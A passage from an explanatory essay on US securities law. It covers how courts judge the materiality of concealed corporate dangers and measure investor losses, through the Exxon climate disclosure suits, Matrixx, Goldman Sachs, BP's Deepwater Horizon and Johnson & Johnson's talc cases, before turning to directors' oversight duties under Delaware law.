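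If the company has a billion shares at $100 each, the danger lowers the value of each share by five cents. Suppose the chief executive tells investors that the plant cannot have such an accident. An investor who learned the truth would value the shares at $99.95 instead of $100, and share prices move by more than that on most mornings. Accountants often start from a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5 percent is probably immaterial, although the SEC's staff has warned companies not to rely on it alone.

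A judge might still find the lie material, because the Supreme Court's test balances the probability of an event against its size but doesn't require multiplying them. Some investors would worry about a one-in-200 chance of losing a tenth of their money more than the expected loss suggests, and some would take the lie as a reason to distrust everything else the chief executive said. The investors would have an easy case only if the concealed danger were large. If engineers had put the chance of an accident at 50 percent, the expected loss would be $5 billion, or $5 a share.

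Courts judge materiality as things stood when the company spoke, not after an accident, when the shares might have fallen by $10 and the danger looks obviously important.

The public's loss is larger than the company's in this example because the company pays for only part of the harm. Making it pay for everything would close the gap only if the company had enough to cover the harm. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. Suppose the same plant could have an accident that does $1 trillion of harm, again with a probability of 0.5 percent, and a court orders full compensation. The victims take everything the company has, which is $100 billion if it has no other creditors, and receive nothing for the remaining $900 billion. The shareholders' expected loss is $500 million, or 0.5 percent of the company's value, while the public's uncompensated expected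 loss is $4.5 billion.

If the accident would instead do $10 trillion of harm, the public's expected loss rises to $49.5 billion, while the shareholders' stays at $500 million. Shareholders' expected loss from a 0.5 percent risk can never exceed 0.5 percent of the company's value, however many people the risk threatens.

### New York's case against Exxon

The New York attorney general's suit against Exxon Mobil tested materiality at a full trial. It grew out of questions from investors. In September 2013 Ceres, a coalition of investors with nearly $3 trillion in assets, asked Exxon how it was planning for climate change, particularly for the possibility that some of its oil and gas would become "stranded", or no longer worth extracting. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, and the Christopher Reynolds Foundation each proposed a shareholder vote on requiring Exxon to report on this. They withdrew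 their proposals after a meeting that December, and in return Exxon published two reports on March 31, 2014.

The reports described a "proxy cost of carbon", a single price representing all the climate policies that governments might adopt. Exxon expected it to approach $60 a ton in developed countries by 2030 and $80 by 2040. Its economists used it to forecast demand for oil and gas. A higher proxy cost lowered their forecasts of demand, the oil price and revenue from any new project.

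Exxon's planners also used a second set of figures for the greenhouse-gas charges a particular project would have to pay, which they entered as an operating expense. These internal figures were generally lower than the proxy cost, and planners could replace them with better local information. In Alberta, where Exxon extracts oil from tar sands, the provincial government taxed only a percentage of emissions, at rates below Exxon's internal default, so the planners used Alberta's rules.

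*Exxon wins first climate change disclosure securities fraud case*, by the Canadian law firm Osler, lists three misrepresentations that the state alleged. The state said that Exxon's internal guidance allowed a lower proxy cost of carbon than the one it gave the public, that Exxon applied no proxy cost to projects in developing countries, and that it used lower costs or none in parts of its business elsewhere, including Alberta. At the start of the trial, the state accepted that Exxon had two sets of figures for two purposes, but argued that investors would have thought there was one. Rex Tillerson, then the chief executive, had told the 2016 shareholders' meeting that Exxon included a price of carbon in all its economic models for investment decisions.

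The state sued under the Martin Act and a companion law against repeated fraud, neither of which requires proof of intent or reliance. It had to prove a material misstatement or omission, and New York courts use the *TSC* test to decide what is material. The trial lasted 12 days, without a jury, and 18 witnesses testified. Near the end, the state dropped two other claims that required proof of intent and reliance.

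In *People v Exxon Mobil Corp* (2019), Justice Barry Ostrager, a trial judge in Manhattan, ruled entirely for Exxon and found that the reports were not misleading. One report stated that business units had to include greenhouse-gas costs "where appropriate" when they sought money for a project, which he read as disclosing a measure separate from the proxy cost.

The judge also found that investors would not have cared. He wrote that no reasonable investor between 2013 and 2016 would have based decisions on speculative costs more than 20 years away on unidentified projects. Exxon had told readers that it did not publish the economic basis of its investment decisions, so they could not have used the figures to value a project. Nobody alleged that the company's annual financial filings were wrong. The state also argued that Exxon should have written down the value of one gas facility in 2015.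 The judge rejected the accounting argument and added that the write-down would have been less than 1 percent of Exxon's market value, too little to be material.

The state presented evidence from only one market analyst, Rodger Reed of Wells Fargo, who covered Exxon and paid attention to climate risk because clients asked about it. He did not read the two reports until about a year after they came out. He recalled learning nothing new from them, and he continued to rate the shares as likely to outperform.

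The state's evidence on the share price was no better. Its expert, Eli Bartov, had not examined whether the shares rose when Exxon published the reports, and Exxon's expert found that they had not risen. Bartov instead looked for falls in the share price when the truth supposedly emerged, using three news items about investigations or lawsuits. The shares fell by a statistically significant amount after only one of them, a *Los Angeles Times* report in January 2016 that California was investigating Exxon. Ostrager reasoned that news of an investigation hurts a company whether or not it has done anything wrong.

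A second expert replaced the internal cost figures with the public ones in 27 of Exxon's project models. He did not show that any project would have become unprofitable, and the average expected return was still 12.7 percent. So even if the state read the reports correctly, the difference between the figures may have been too small to matter to an investor.

Ostrager wrote that he did not mean to absolve Exxon of responsibility for contributing to climate change, which the company did not dispute. But he called the suit "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case."

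Under the Martin Act, the state did not have to prove what Exxon's executives knew or intended. Most of the evidence for that was in Exxon's hands, but the state could have looked for it anyway in the millions of pages that its three-and-a-half-year investigation produced. Evidence of materiality has to come from investors. The state had said it would call investors to testify that Exxon misled them, and it called none. A private plaintiff has to prove much more, but would at least be an investor who had bought the shares.

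The ruling is weakest in its treatment of Reed, the state's own analyst. He wrote in a research note that Exxon placed a proxy cost of $20 to $80 a ton on all its future developments, and he praised the company as "ahead of the curve" on climate risk. He had apparently misunderstood the reports in the way the state said investors would, and thought better of Exxon because of it. The judge reasoned in a footnote that the mistake should not have affected Reed's overall view of the shares.

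He also concentrated on trading and the share price, although information can be material to a shareholder's vote too, which was the issue in *TSC*. Arjuna and the foundation had given up a shareholder vote in exchange for the reports. This suggests that the subject mattered to some shareholders, though it doesn't show that the gap between the two sets of figures mattered to them. Natasha Lamb of Arjuna, the state's first witness, testified that she was interested in Exxon's "big-picture approach" and that Exxon had published the reports in good faith.

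### The investors' suit in Texas

A federal judge in Dallas had already read the same reports differently. Pedro Ramirez, a shareholder, had sued Exxon there in November 2016, and a Pennsylvania carpenters' pension fund took over as lead plaintiff. The investors said Exxon had misdescribed its carbon costs and overstated both its oil-sands reserves at Kearl in Alberta and the value of its Rocky Mountain gas fields. In August 2018 Judge Ed Kinkeade refused to dismiss most of the case. According to Law360 (2018), he held that Exxon's disclosure gave the impression that the company used one carbon cost across the whole business. After its victory in New York, Exxon asked him to reconsider. He refused in March 2022 without giving reasons, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corp*.

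The carbon claims failed when the investors sought to sue as a class and Exxon argued that its statements had not affected the share price. In *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas declined to certify a class for those claims. Exxon's expert had reviewed 480 analysts' reports from around the time that news of the New York investigation broke. Six commented on it, and none of those analysts thought it important enough to change a price target. On June 2, 2017, the New York attorney general filed a document containing all the climate allegations the investors relied on, and the shares did not fall significantly. Judge Kinkeade thought the evidence supported Exxon's assertion that "the market did not care" about the state investigations.

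He did certify a class for the claims about reserves and gas fields. On October 28, 2016, Exxon had announced that it might have to remove 3.6 billion barrels of oil sands and another billion barrels in North America from its official count of proved reserves. The shares fell, and analysts wrote of their surprise and dismay. Proved reserves are the oil and gas that a company can extract at a profit under existing conditions, whereas the carbon figures concerned costs decades away.

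When the case reached a jury in April 2026, it no longer included the climate claims. A&O Shearman's *Fifth Circuit Securities Litigation Quarterly* (2026) lists the three statements on trial, all from Exxon's 2015 annual report. They concerned the Kearl reserves, prices and costs at Kearl, and the decision not to write down the Rocky Mountain gas fields. The investors sought about $3 billion. On May 14, after deliberating for less than four hours, the jury found for Exxon and its former executives on every claim, according to *ExxonMobil Wins Complete Defense Verdict in Rare Securities Class Action Jury Trial* (2026) by Paul, Weiss, one of Exxon's law firms.

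Such verdicts are very rare. The D&O Diary's *Rare Securities Suit Trial Results in Defense Verdict in ExxonMobil Case* (2026) counts about 30 trials among more than 7,000 securities class actions since 1996. The post also notes that the climate allegations, a major part of the original complaint, had become much less prominent by the trial.

Exxon's lawyers told the jury that employees had tried to follow the rules and that nobody had intended to deceive. The Texas investors had to prove intent, which New York had not, as Ross Todd notes in his interview with the lawyers, *Three Firms. One Trial Team. $3 Billion on the Line* (2026). Exxon's lead trial lawyer, Tom Melsheimer, said the investors had no email or other document showing that anyone had falsified a number (Shrake, *Dallas Jury Clears ExxonMobil in Securities Fraud Case*, 2026). Exxon therefore won the two trials on different grounds,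 and neither victory depended on how much it had contributed to climate change.

### Massachusetts and the company's customers

Massachusetts sued Exxon in October 2019, during the New York trial. Its attorney general accused the company of deceiving investors and consumers in violation of the state's consumer protection law. Exxon argued that the suit was an attempt to silence its opinions, but a state judge rejected that argument in June 2021, Insurance Journal reported. The state's highest court also ruled against Exxon in May 2022, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*. It held that the law Exxon relied on, which protects people from suits meant to stop them petitioning the government, does not apply to enforcement actions by the attorney general.

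The case was still in discovery in 2026, and the two sides disagreed about how much more Exxon had to hand over. *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that the state described evidence it had collected, some of it previously undisclosed, in a filing that April. Aaron Regunberg, a critic of the company, gives an example in *New documents show just how much Exxon knew* (2026). Joseph Weissman, a scientist in Exxon's former programme to make fuel from algae, testified that a press release about the programme was "patently false" and that he had told the company so. One internal memo described the aim as making consumers believe that Exxon was committed to helping solve climate change. Exxon is also suing the state over its handling of a public records request, and filed a new version of that complaint in May 2026, according to Bloomberg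 Law's *Exxon, Massachusetts Clash Over Climate Damages, Public Records* (2026).

Evidence like Weissman's would not help an investor much unless algae fuel affected Exxon's value. It could help the consumer claims much more, because under Massachusetts law a statement is deceptive if it could lead a reasonable customer to act differently. If drivers would have bought their petrol elsewhere, that may matter even if no shareholder would have sold. But the state's investor claims may face the same objections as New York's.

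*New Jersey's Middlesex County Sues Big Oil Over Escalating Climate Impacts* (Drugmand, 2026) reported in October that the Supreme Court was about to hear a case against oil companies, and that a ruling for the industry could end dozens of other climate suits. Massachusetts's suit against Exxon may be less at risk because it is about what the company told people rather than the damage done by a warming climate. In 2020 a federal court sent the suit back to state court after finding that it raised only state-law claims.

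### A cold remedy

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors persuaded the Supreme Court that harm to a small number of people could be material. Matrixx made about 70 percent of its sales from Zicam, a cold remedy applied inside the nose. Between 1999 and 2003, medical researchers told the company about patients who had lost their sense of smell after using the remedy. One of the researchers, Bruce Jafek of the University of Colorado, was about to present findings on eleven such patients at a conference when Matrixx told him he could not use its name or the names of its products.

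In October 2003 Matrixx told investors that Zicam was poised for growth, and it later raised its revenue forecast. After news that regulators were looking into the complaints, Matrixx called reports linking Zicam to loss of smell "completely unfounded and misleading". On February 6, 2004, a national television programme reported on Jafek's findings, and the shares fell from $13.05 to $9.94.

Matrixx argued that reports of bad reactions could not be material unless there were enough to show a statistically significant risk. The Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Sotomayor pointed out that doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so investors may too. But companies that sell medicines receive such reports all the time, so their mere existence does not make them material. A judge has to look at their source, content and context. Here medical experts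 had suggested a plausible cause, the product was the company's main source of income, and customers who heard that it might destroy their sense of smell could buy another cold remedy.

The harm to eleven patients was far smaller than the harm from climate change, but it threatened Matrixx's income much more directly. Investors could see that Matrixx might lose customers, and therefore revenue, over the next few months. Exxon's customers would not stop buying fuel because its planners had used Alberta's tax rate in their spreadsheets, and many of the projects in those spreadsheets never went ahead.

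Jafek's findings were also specific, concerning a named product and an injury that a doctor had examined. Exxon, by contrast, had described its carbon accounting in general terms and withheld the details an investor would need to use it. The market also did not know what Matrixx knew, whereas Exxon's investors already knew from its annual reports that governments might restrict fossil fuels. They didn't know how Exxon's internal figures differed from the public one, but the share price barely reacted when the state published its account of the difference in June 2017.

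The comparison somewhat overstates the Matrixx investors' success. They had won only the right to proceed with their suit, on facts that the Court had to assume were true, and the carbon claims against Exxon had survived the same stage in Texas. Judges are often reluctant to call a fact immaterial before they have seen the evidence. Still, the differences suggest that investors can sue most easily over a dangerous product that provides most of a company's income, and that pollution is among the hardest harms to sue over when it falls on strangers and the company may never have to pay for it.

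### Harm that comes back to the company

Many investors argue that the distinction is fading, because companies increasingly have to pay for the harm they do. Regulators fine them, victims sue, customers leave and insurers charge them more, so even an investor who cares only about money has reason to ask about safety and pollution. Ceres made this argument to Exxon in 2013, writing that it only wanted to help long-term investors understand the company's planning, not to get it out of fossil fuels. Reed testified that clients who followed environmental and social issues raised the same questions.

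A bolder version of the argument relies on pension funds and index funds owning shares in almost every large company. Suppose that $15 billion of the $60 billion of public harm in the invented example falls on other listed companies, through flooded factories or sick workers. A fund that owns 1 percent of every listed company would lose $100 million on its shares in the plant's owner and $150 million on the rest, so most of its loss would come from harm that the owner never pays for.

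That may be a good reason for such a fund to press companies about safety, but it fits the legal test badly. An index fund buys whatever is in its index, so news about one plant does not change its decision to trade. The argument is stronger for its votes. But courts have usually pictured an investor judging one company's shares, and the Exxon judges looked for evidence in analysts' reports and share prices.

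The more cautious version is also weaker than it seems. If a company will have to pay for a harm, the ordinary test already covers it, as it did for Matrixx. If the company will not have to pay, or will pay only decades later, calling the harm a financial risk does not make that risk large. For an investor in 2014 who discounted at 10 percent a year, a cost of $80 in 2040 was equivalent to less than $7. At 3 percent, closer to the rates economists often use for harm to society, it was equivalent to about $37.

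A judge looking at a report published today might find that investors care more about carbon than they did in 2014, but the test would still be what investors want to know. The SEC used the same test in March 2024, when it adopted a rule requiring companies to disclose climate risks that were material to their business. It suspended the rule within weeks, after opponents sued, and voted a year later to stop defending it. The European Union went further in its 2022 directive on sustainability reporting, which uses a standard called double materiality. Under this standard, a company must report how it affects people and the environment even if those effects don't change its profits. The EU has since exempted most of the companies the directive originally covered.

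## How much of the share-price fall counts

Investors can recover money from a company that lied about a danger only if the lie affected the price they paid and later caused them a loss. If the shares fall sharply after an accident, the company and its investors argue over how much of the fall came from the lie and how much from the accident. In a large case, their estimates can differ by billions of dollars.

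### Reliance on the price

To use the fraud-on-the-market presumption from *Basic v. Levinson*, investors have to show that the statement was public and material, that the shares traded in an efficient market, and that they bought after the statement and before the truth came out. They don't have to prove materiality until after the judge certifies the class, because the answer will be the same for every investor.

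In *Halliburton v. Erica P. John Fund* (2014), Halliburton, an oil-services company whose investors said it had understated its liability for asbestos, asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Basic*. The Court kept the presumption but let companies rebut it at the class certification stage by proving that the statement had no effect on the share price, known as "price impact". Both sides usually hire economists to carry out event studies. The economists estimate how the shares should have moved on a particular day, based on what the market and the industry did, and check whether the actual movement differed by more than ordinary daily noise.

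Event studies seldom find that a company's reassurance about safety moved its share price that day. Investors in a chemical company, for example, already assume that its plants are safe, so the price doesn't move when the company tells them so again. Shareholders who sue over a false reassurance therefore argue that it kept the price from falling, a theory called price maintenance or inflation maintenance. Under this theory, the price impact is the amount the shares would have dropped if the company had told the truth.

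Nobody can directly observe how much a company's statement inflated its share price. Lawyers infer it from the fall in price on a later day when bad news came out, arguing that the news corrected the statement.

### Goldman Sachs and the vague reassurance

In April 2010 the SEC accused Goldman Sachs of selling a mortgage-linked investment without telling buyers that a hedge fund betting against it had helped choose its contents. Goldman's shares fell about 13 percent that day, and the company later paid $550 million to settle the SEC's case. Shareholders led by the Arkansas teachers' pension fund sued over general statements in Goldman's reports, such as "our clients' interests always come first" and a description of its "extensive procedures and controls" for conflicts of interest.

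In *Goldman Sachs v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021), the Supreme Court told judges to consider how generic a statement was when deciding whether it had affected the price, even though the same evidence bears on materiality. It warned that inferring earlier price inflation from a later fall becomes less reliable when the statement was vague and the bad news specific. It gave the example of a company that expresses "faith in our business model" and later reports that its quarterly earnings missed expectations. A price fall after the earnings report would not by itself show that investors had paid more because of the earlier statement. The Court left the burden of proof on the company and took no position on whether price maintenance is a valid theory.

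In August 2023 the Second Circuit decertified the Goldman class. According to Cooley's *Second Circuit Confirms That Corrective Disclosure Mismatch May Preclude Class Certification* (2023), the court could not conclude that Goldman's generic statements had affected the share price when the alleged correction was so specific. Judges in this situation ask how a "truthful substitute" for the statement would have affected the price. If Goldman had admitted, in equally general terms, that its controls did not catch every conflict, investors might well not have reacted.

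Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), the law firm that represented Goldman, described the decision as a roadmap for companies defending event-driven suits. A company that fails to get claims over its vague statements dismissed as puffery can now challenge them again, using economists' evidence, before the court certifies a class. The decision would have helped Massey much less, because its correction replaced the specific injury rates it had published.

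### What counts as a loss

Investors must show more than that the price was too high on the day they bought. Dura Pharmaceuticals had told investors that it expected approval for a new asthma spray device. In February 1998 it announced poor drug sales, and its shares lost almost half their value in a day. That November it disclosed that regulators would not approve the device, and the shares dipped but almost fully recovered within a week. Investors who had bought before the February announcement sued over the device, arguing that they had lost money as soon as they paid an inflated price.

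In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A buyer who pays an inflated price receives a share worth that price, and can sell it the next day without losing anything. The loss comes only when the truth reaches the market, and even then a lower price may reflect changed economic conditions, bad sales or other news. The Court said that securities suits protect investors from losses that misstatements cause, and do not provide "broad insurance against market losses". Investors must prove this link, called loss causation, to win their case, but not to get a class certified.

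### Forty cents or twenty dollars

Suppose a refinery company's shares would be worth $100 if a serious accident were impossible and $80 after one happened. The company's statements imply the chance of an accident is 1 percent, so the shares trade at $99.80, which is $100 less 1 percent of $20. The executives know the chance is 3 percent. If the market knew it too, the shares would trade at $99.40. Each buyer therefore overpays by $0.40 a share.

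Then the accident happens, and the price drops from $99.80 to $80, a fall of $19.80. If the company had been honest, the buyers would have paid $99.40 and lost $19.40. Provided they would still have bought at that lower price, the lie made them $0.40 worse off, and they would have lost the other $19.40 anyway.

| How the court measures the damage | Per share | For 100 million shares | What it assumes |
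|---|---|---|---|
| No price impact | $0 | $0 | The company proves that its statements did not affect the price. |
| Price inflation, or "out-of-pocket" loss | $0.40 | $40 million | Investors would have bought anyway, at the price an informed market would have set. |
| Materialisation of the risk | $19.80 | $1.98 billion | Investors would not have bought at all if they had known the true risk. |

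An event study would not help either side much with the $0.40, because an effect that small would be lost in the daily noise. But the burden is on the company, and failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none.

The usual method of calculating inflation can also produce $19.80 by mistake. An economist takes the fall on the day the truth emerged and assumes that the price had been too high by that amount since the lie. This works well if the truth emerges by itself. If an inspector had published the 3 percent figure and there had been no accident, the shares would have fallen by $0.40. When the truth emerges through an accident, however, the method wrongly counts the cost of the accident as inflation that had been in the price since the lie.

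The 1995 act caps damages at the difference between the price the investor paid and the average price over the 90 days after the correction. If the refinery's shares averaged $92 in those 90 days, an investor who bought at $99.80 could recover at most $7.80 a share, even under the theory most favourable to investors.

Now suppose the accident has already happened. The company says it will cost $5 a share, but the executives know it will cost $20. The shares trade at $95 until the truth comes out, then fall to $80. People who bought at $95 overpaid by $15 and lost $15. The price fall is a good measure of the overpayment here because the company lied about the size of something that had already happened, not about the chance that it would happen.

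### BP before and after the explosion

BP investors brought both kinds of claim after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil escaped from BP's well for 87 days. By late June the company's New York-listed shares had lost more than half their value.

Investors who bought before the Deepwater Horizon explosion complained that BP had exaggerated its progress on safety. After a 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, an independent panel recommended changes, and BP repeatedly told investors that it was carrying them out. It said a new safety management system covered all its businesses worldwide, without mentioning that the system did not govern sites owned by contractors, such as the Deepwater Horizon. Investors who bought after the Deepwater Horizon explosion complained that BP had put the leak at about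 5,000 barrels a day when its internal estimates were much higher. The actual flow was about 60,000 barrels a day.

In *Ludlow v. BP, P.L.C.* (2015), the Fifth Circuit upheld a lower court's decision to let the later buyers sue as a class but not the earlier ones. The later buyers sought the amount by which BP's low estimates had inflated the share price. Their economist, Chad Coffman, identified six days on which the shares fell on news that the spill was worse than BP had admitted or that its costs were rising. He treated those falls, after adjusting for the market and the industry, as the price losing that inflation. Someone who bought early in the spill would therefore recover more than someone who bought after several of the six days.

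Some of the six days fitted the claim badly. On one, BP's directors were discussing alternatives to paying a dividend, though on another the Coast Guard announced that the estimated leak was five times larger than previously thought. The trial judge had found it hard to see how pressure over the dividend "corrected" a statement about barrels of oil. The Fifth Circuit agreed that the investors could not recover losses caused by the spill itself. But a court could remove from Coffman's model any day that turned out to be irrelevant. Whether a day was relevant would have the same answer for everyone in the class, so it could be decided later.

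The earlier buyers wanted compensation for most of the fall caused by the spill, arguing that BP had understated the risk of a catastrophe that then happened. The judges illustrated the difficulty with invented figures. Suppose the true risk of a major spill was 2 percent and BP had stated it as 0.5 percent. A cautious pension fund barred by its rules from accepting a risk above 1 percent would never have bought the shares, so the lie may have caused its entire loss. A bolder fund might have bought them anyway at a slightly lower price. Paying the bolder fund for the whole fall would compensate it for a risk it was willing to take.

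Coffman's model could not separate the two kinds of investor, so a court would have had to question them one by one. The Supreme Court had ruled in an antitrust case, *Comcast v. Behrend* (2013), that a class's method of calculating damages must match its theory of what the defendant did wrong. The Fifth Circuit added that investors who say they would have sold because of the risk itself are claiming to have relied on something other than the price, which undercuts the presumption from *Basic*.

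The court's second reason is less convincing. Hardly anybody buys shares for the price alone, and *Basic* has never required it. An investor can care about the danger of an oil spill and still trust the market price to reflect that danger. But the first reason is hard to answer as long as the investors insist on recovering for the whole fall.

A commentary in the D&O Diary concluded that the decision essentially ends such cases in the Fifth Circuit. That is roughly true of class actions, but the court expressly left open whether the theory could work for an investor suing alone. It also accepted that the bolder fund would be entitled to whatever it had overpaid. The earlier buyers might therefore have had a class if they had sought only the overpayment from the start, though the sum would have been far smaller. After two failed attempts, they asked to try again with a different theory of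 damages, and the trial judge refused.

The investors who had bought BP shares before the explosion asked the Supreme Court to intervene, as Troutman's *High Court Review Sought in Deepwater Horizon Securities Litigation* describes, and it declined in 2016. That June, BP agreed to pay $175 million to a class of investors who had bought in the weeks after the explosion. The earlier buyers, who had lost money because of the disaster itself, received nothing from the class settlement. The spill cost BP more than $60 billion in all, most of it for clean-up and payments to victims and governments.

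### Which cases should succeed

Fox and Mitts, who teach law at Columbia, argue that courts in event-driven cases have been wrong to use the fall in share price on the day of a disaster, because it is almost never a reasonable measure of how much an earlier statement had inflated the price. They would usually look at what the price did when the company made the statement. If investors can prove a misstatement and scienter, Fox and Mitts would impose liability when the statement's effect on the price reached a threshold, set by weighing the benefits of these suits against the cost of running them.

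Fox and Mitts make an exception because a lie may leave the price unchanged when the truth, or even silence, would have made it fall. Suppose a rival refinery explodes because of a faulty valve, and analysts ask our refinery company whether it uses the same one. If the company refuses to answer, they will assume that it does. It falsely says that it doesn't, and the price stays the same. A month later an inspector reports that the valve is in every unit, and the shares fall $6, or 6 percent. Fox and Mitts would allow this claim if the fall exceeded the threshold, because the market would have drawn a bad conclusion from silence and the fall is a fair measure of what the lie was worth. If the truth emerged because the company's own refinery blew up, the claim would fail, because the drop in price would combine the value of the lie with the cost of the explosion.

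By this test, the BP investors who bought after the explosion had a good claim, at least for the days when the news was about the oil. The investors who bought earlier would probably have lost. Claims over most companies' safety reassurances would also fail, because a routine reassurance rarely moves the price much and investors seldom panic when a company omits one.

The test has the awkward result that a company hiding a danger is safer from this kind of suit if the danger stays hidden until the explosion than if an inspector exposes it first.

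Investors' lawyers reply that their clients bought a risk that had been hidden from them. The BP investors said they had been "defrauded into taking a greater risk than disclosed" and had lost the chance to sell. If a car dealer lies about the brakes and the car crashes, few people would limit the buyer's claim to the difference in price between cars with good and bad brakes. Some courts have accepted versions of this argument. The Second Circuit, for example, has held that a misstatement causes a loss if the loss came from a risk within the "zone of risk" that the misstatement concealed.

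The problem with the comparison is that investors will accept a known risk if the share price reflects it. Some would have bought the refinery shares at $99.40 knowing about the 3 percent risk, and would have had no complaint about losing $19.40. A payment of $0.40 fully compensates those investors.

The lawyers' better argument is about deterrence. Investors tend to sue after accidents, and rarely discover a lie if no accident follows. If damages are limited to the overcharge, a company that overcharges by $0.40 a share and has a 3 percent chance of an accident can expect to pay only 1.2 cents a share, even if investors always win. For its expected payment to match the overcharge, it would have to pay $13.33 a share after an accident. Paying the full fall of $19.80 gives an expected payment of about 59 cents, which is too much but closer to the overcharge than 1.2 cents.

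Investors cannot recover $13.33 in court, because the 1934 act limits them to their actual damages. But damages set at the economically correct measure of an investor's loss give a company very little reason to tell the truth about a small chance of disaster. Regulators and injured people can also sue, and what they recover may deter the company far more than either figure.

### Baby powder and old news

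An investor suit against Johnson & Johnson (J&J) depends on whether investors already knew the truth about its baby powder when the shares fell. For decades the company made the powder from talc, a mineral that can contain asbestos, and told the public that its talc was asbestos-free. A San Diego County pension fund leads a class of people who bought J&J shares between February 22, 2013, and December 13, 2018. They claim that the reassurances kept the share price from falling until the truth came out in stages, not that they raised it.

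The investors rely on six disclosures. The four published between September 2017 and February 2018 were two press releases from law firms, an article on a legal news site and a blog post about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. In July 2018 a Missouri jury ordered J&J to pay $4.69 billion to women who blamed its talc for their ovarian cancer. On December 14, 2018, Reuters reported that the company had known for decades that its talc was sometimes contaminated. The shares fell nearly 10 percent that day, cutting the company's value by roughly $40 billion.

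J&J argued that most of this information was already public. Lawyers had discussed the documents in open court, and some of the documents were online. If an efficient market had already priced in the information, repeating it could not have corrected anything, and the falls must have had another cause.

The Third Circuit upheld the class by two votes to one in *San Diego County Employees Retirement Association v. Johnson & Johnson* (2025). The majority did not decide whether a correction has to contain new facts, because it thought public facts could still send the market a new signal. A more credible source might repeat them to a wider audience, or an expert might piece together scattered facts that few investors could have assembled. The Reuters journalists had gone through thousands of pages from trials and document dumps. The evidence the jury heard was technically public, but investors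 learned from the verdict that ordinary people found it convincing.

Under the fraud-on-the-market theory, the investors need an efficient market to show that they relied on J&J's statements, but they also need that market to have overlooked public documents for months. Both can be true if "efficient" means that prices respond quickly to what traders know, rather than to everything stored on a website. Even the dissenting judge, Cindy Chung, agreed that documents buried in hard-to-use online archives were not publicly known, and that the Reuters investigation contained new information.

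Chung objected that the trial judge had certified the class without deciding whether most of the disclosures were new or whether they corrected anything J&J had said. The July verdict might have changed only the market's estimate of J&J's legal bills. The dates also matter because people who bought after the truth was out have no claim. Chung pointed out that the class period starts in February 2013, although the first challenged safety statement came in January 2014. If an early disclosure had fully corrected J&J's earlier statements, part of the class period might have lasted only two days.

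J&J also argued that some of the fall in December 2018 reflected damage to its reputation and the prospect of more lawsuits, and that it should not have to pay investors for either. The majority answered that both were foreseeable results of exposing the alleged fraud. That seems right for the lawsuits. If the talc was contaminated, J&J already faced that liability when the investors bought, so an honest account in 2013 would have lowered the price for the same reason. The size of that drop is harder to estimate, because nobody knew then how juries would react. This problem resembles the refinery's. A jury that finds for the investors may still have to decide how much of the later fall came from events that nobody could have priced in 2013.

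Business groups worried about the ruling's effects beyond J&J. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges Supreme Court to Clarify Disclosure Limits of “Fraud-on-the-Market” Theory* (2026) warned of a wave of abusive suits if lawyers could build a class on "new signals" from stale information. The decision's effect is limited because it is not binding precedent, even within the Third Circuit. J&J asked the Supreme Court to clarify its Goldman ruling, but the Court declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J Denied Supreme Court Review of Investor Class Certification* (2026).

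In a quarterly filing that July, Johnson & Johnson (2026) reported that the investors' suit had reached expert discovery, when each side examines the other's economists. About 76,000 people were then suing the company over injuries they blamed on talc. Days later it agreed to commit $5.5 billion to resolving talc-related cancer claims (Claims Journal, *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims*, 2026).

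## Directors' duty to watch for danger, and to whom it is owed

A shareholder who cannot show that a lie moved the share price may still be able to bring an oversight claim against the directors, which requires no misstatement, trade or event study. The shareholder alleges that the directors were disloyal to the company because they failed to monitor a central danger or ignored warnings about it. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder brings it as a derivative suit, usually in Delaware. William Allen, the judge who set out the modern rule there in 1996, called it possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on.

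### Carelessness and bad faith

The directors of a Delaware company owe it two main duties, care and loyalty. When a shareholder challenges one of their decisions, the judge starts from the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was good for the company. A bad result does not rebut the presumption. Companies make money by taking risks, and directors would approve very few risky projects if they had to pay personally for every failure.

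A shareholder can rebut the presumption by proving gross negligence, which breaches the duty of care, but would usually win no damages. Since 1986 Delaware has let companies put a clause in their charters that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have one. Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, points out that the clause does not cover disloyalty. So after a disaster shareholders try to prove that the directors were disloyal.

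In 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Allis-Chalmers, an equipment maker whose employees had fixed prices, had no duty to look for wrongdoing until something made them suspicious. Allen took a stricter view in the Caremark case, which gave the oversight claim its other name. Caremark International, a health-care company, had pleaded guilty to a felony and paid about $250 million over its payments to doctors who sent it patients. Allen thought the shareholders' suit was weak and approved a modest settlement, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that news of possible law-breaking reaches them.

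The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors who knowingly neglect their oversight are disloyal, even if they gain nothing by it. They can do this by making no effort to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or by having such a system and consciously failing to monitor it. Most claims of the second kind accuse the directors of ignoring "red flags", meaning signs that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm.

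Either way, the shareholder has to prove bad faith. According to the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, directors who try to set up a reasonable system and attend to it have met their duty, and gross negligence is not enough to make them liable. A director who reads a safety report and misjudges it has been careless at worst, while one who tells staff to stop sending safety reports because the findings might be expensive has acted in bad faith.

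### Getting past the board

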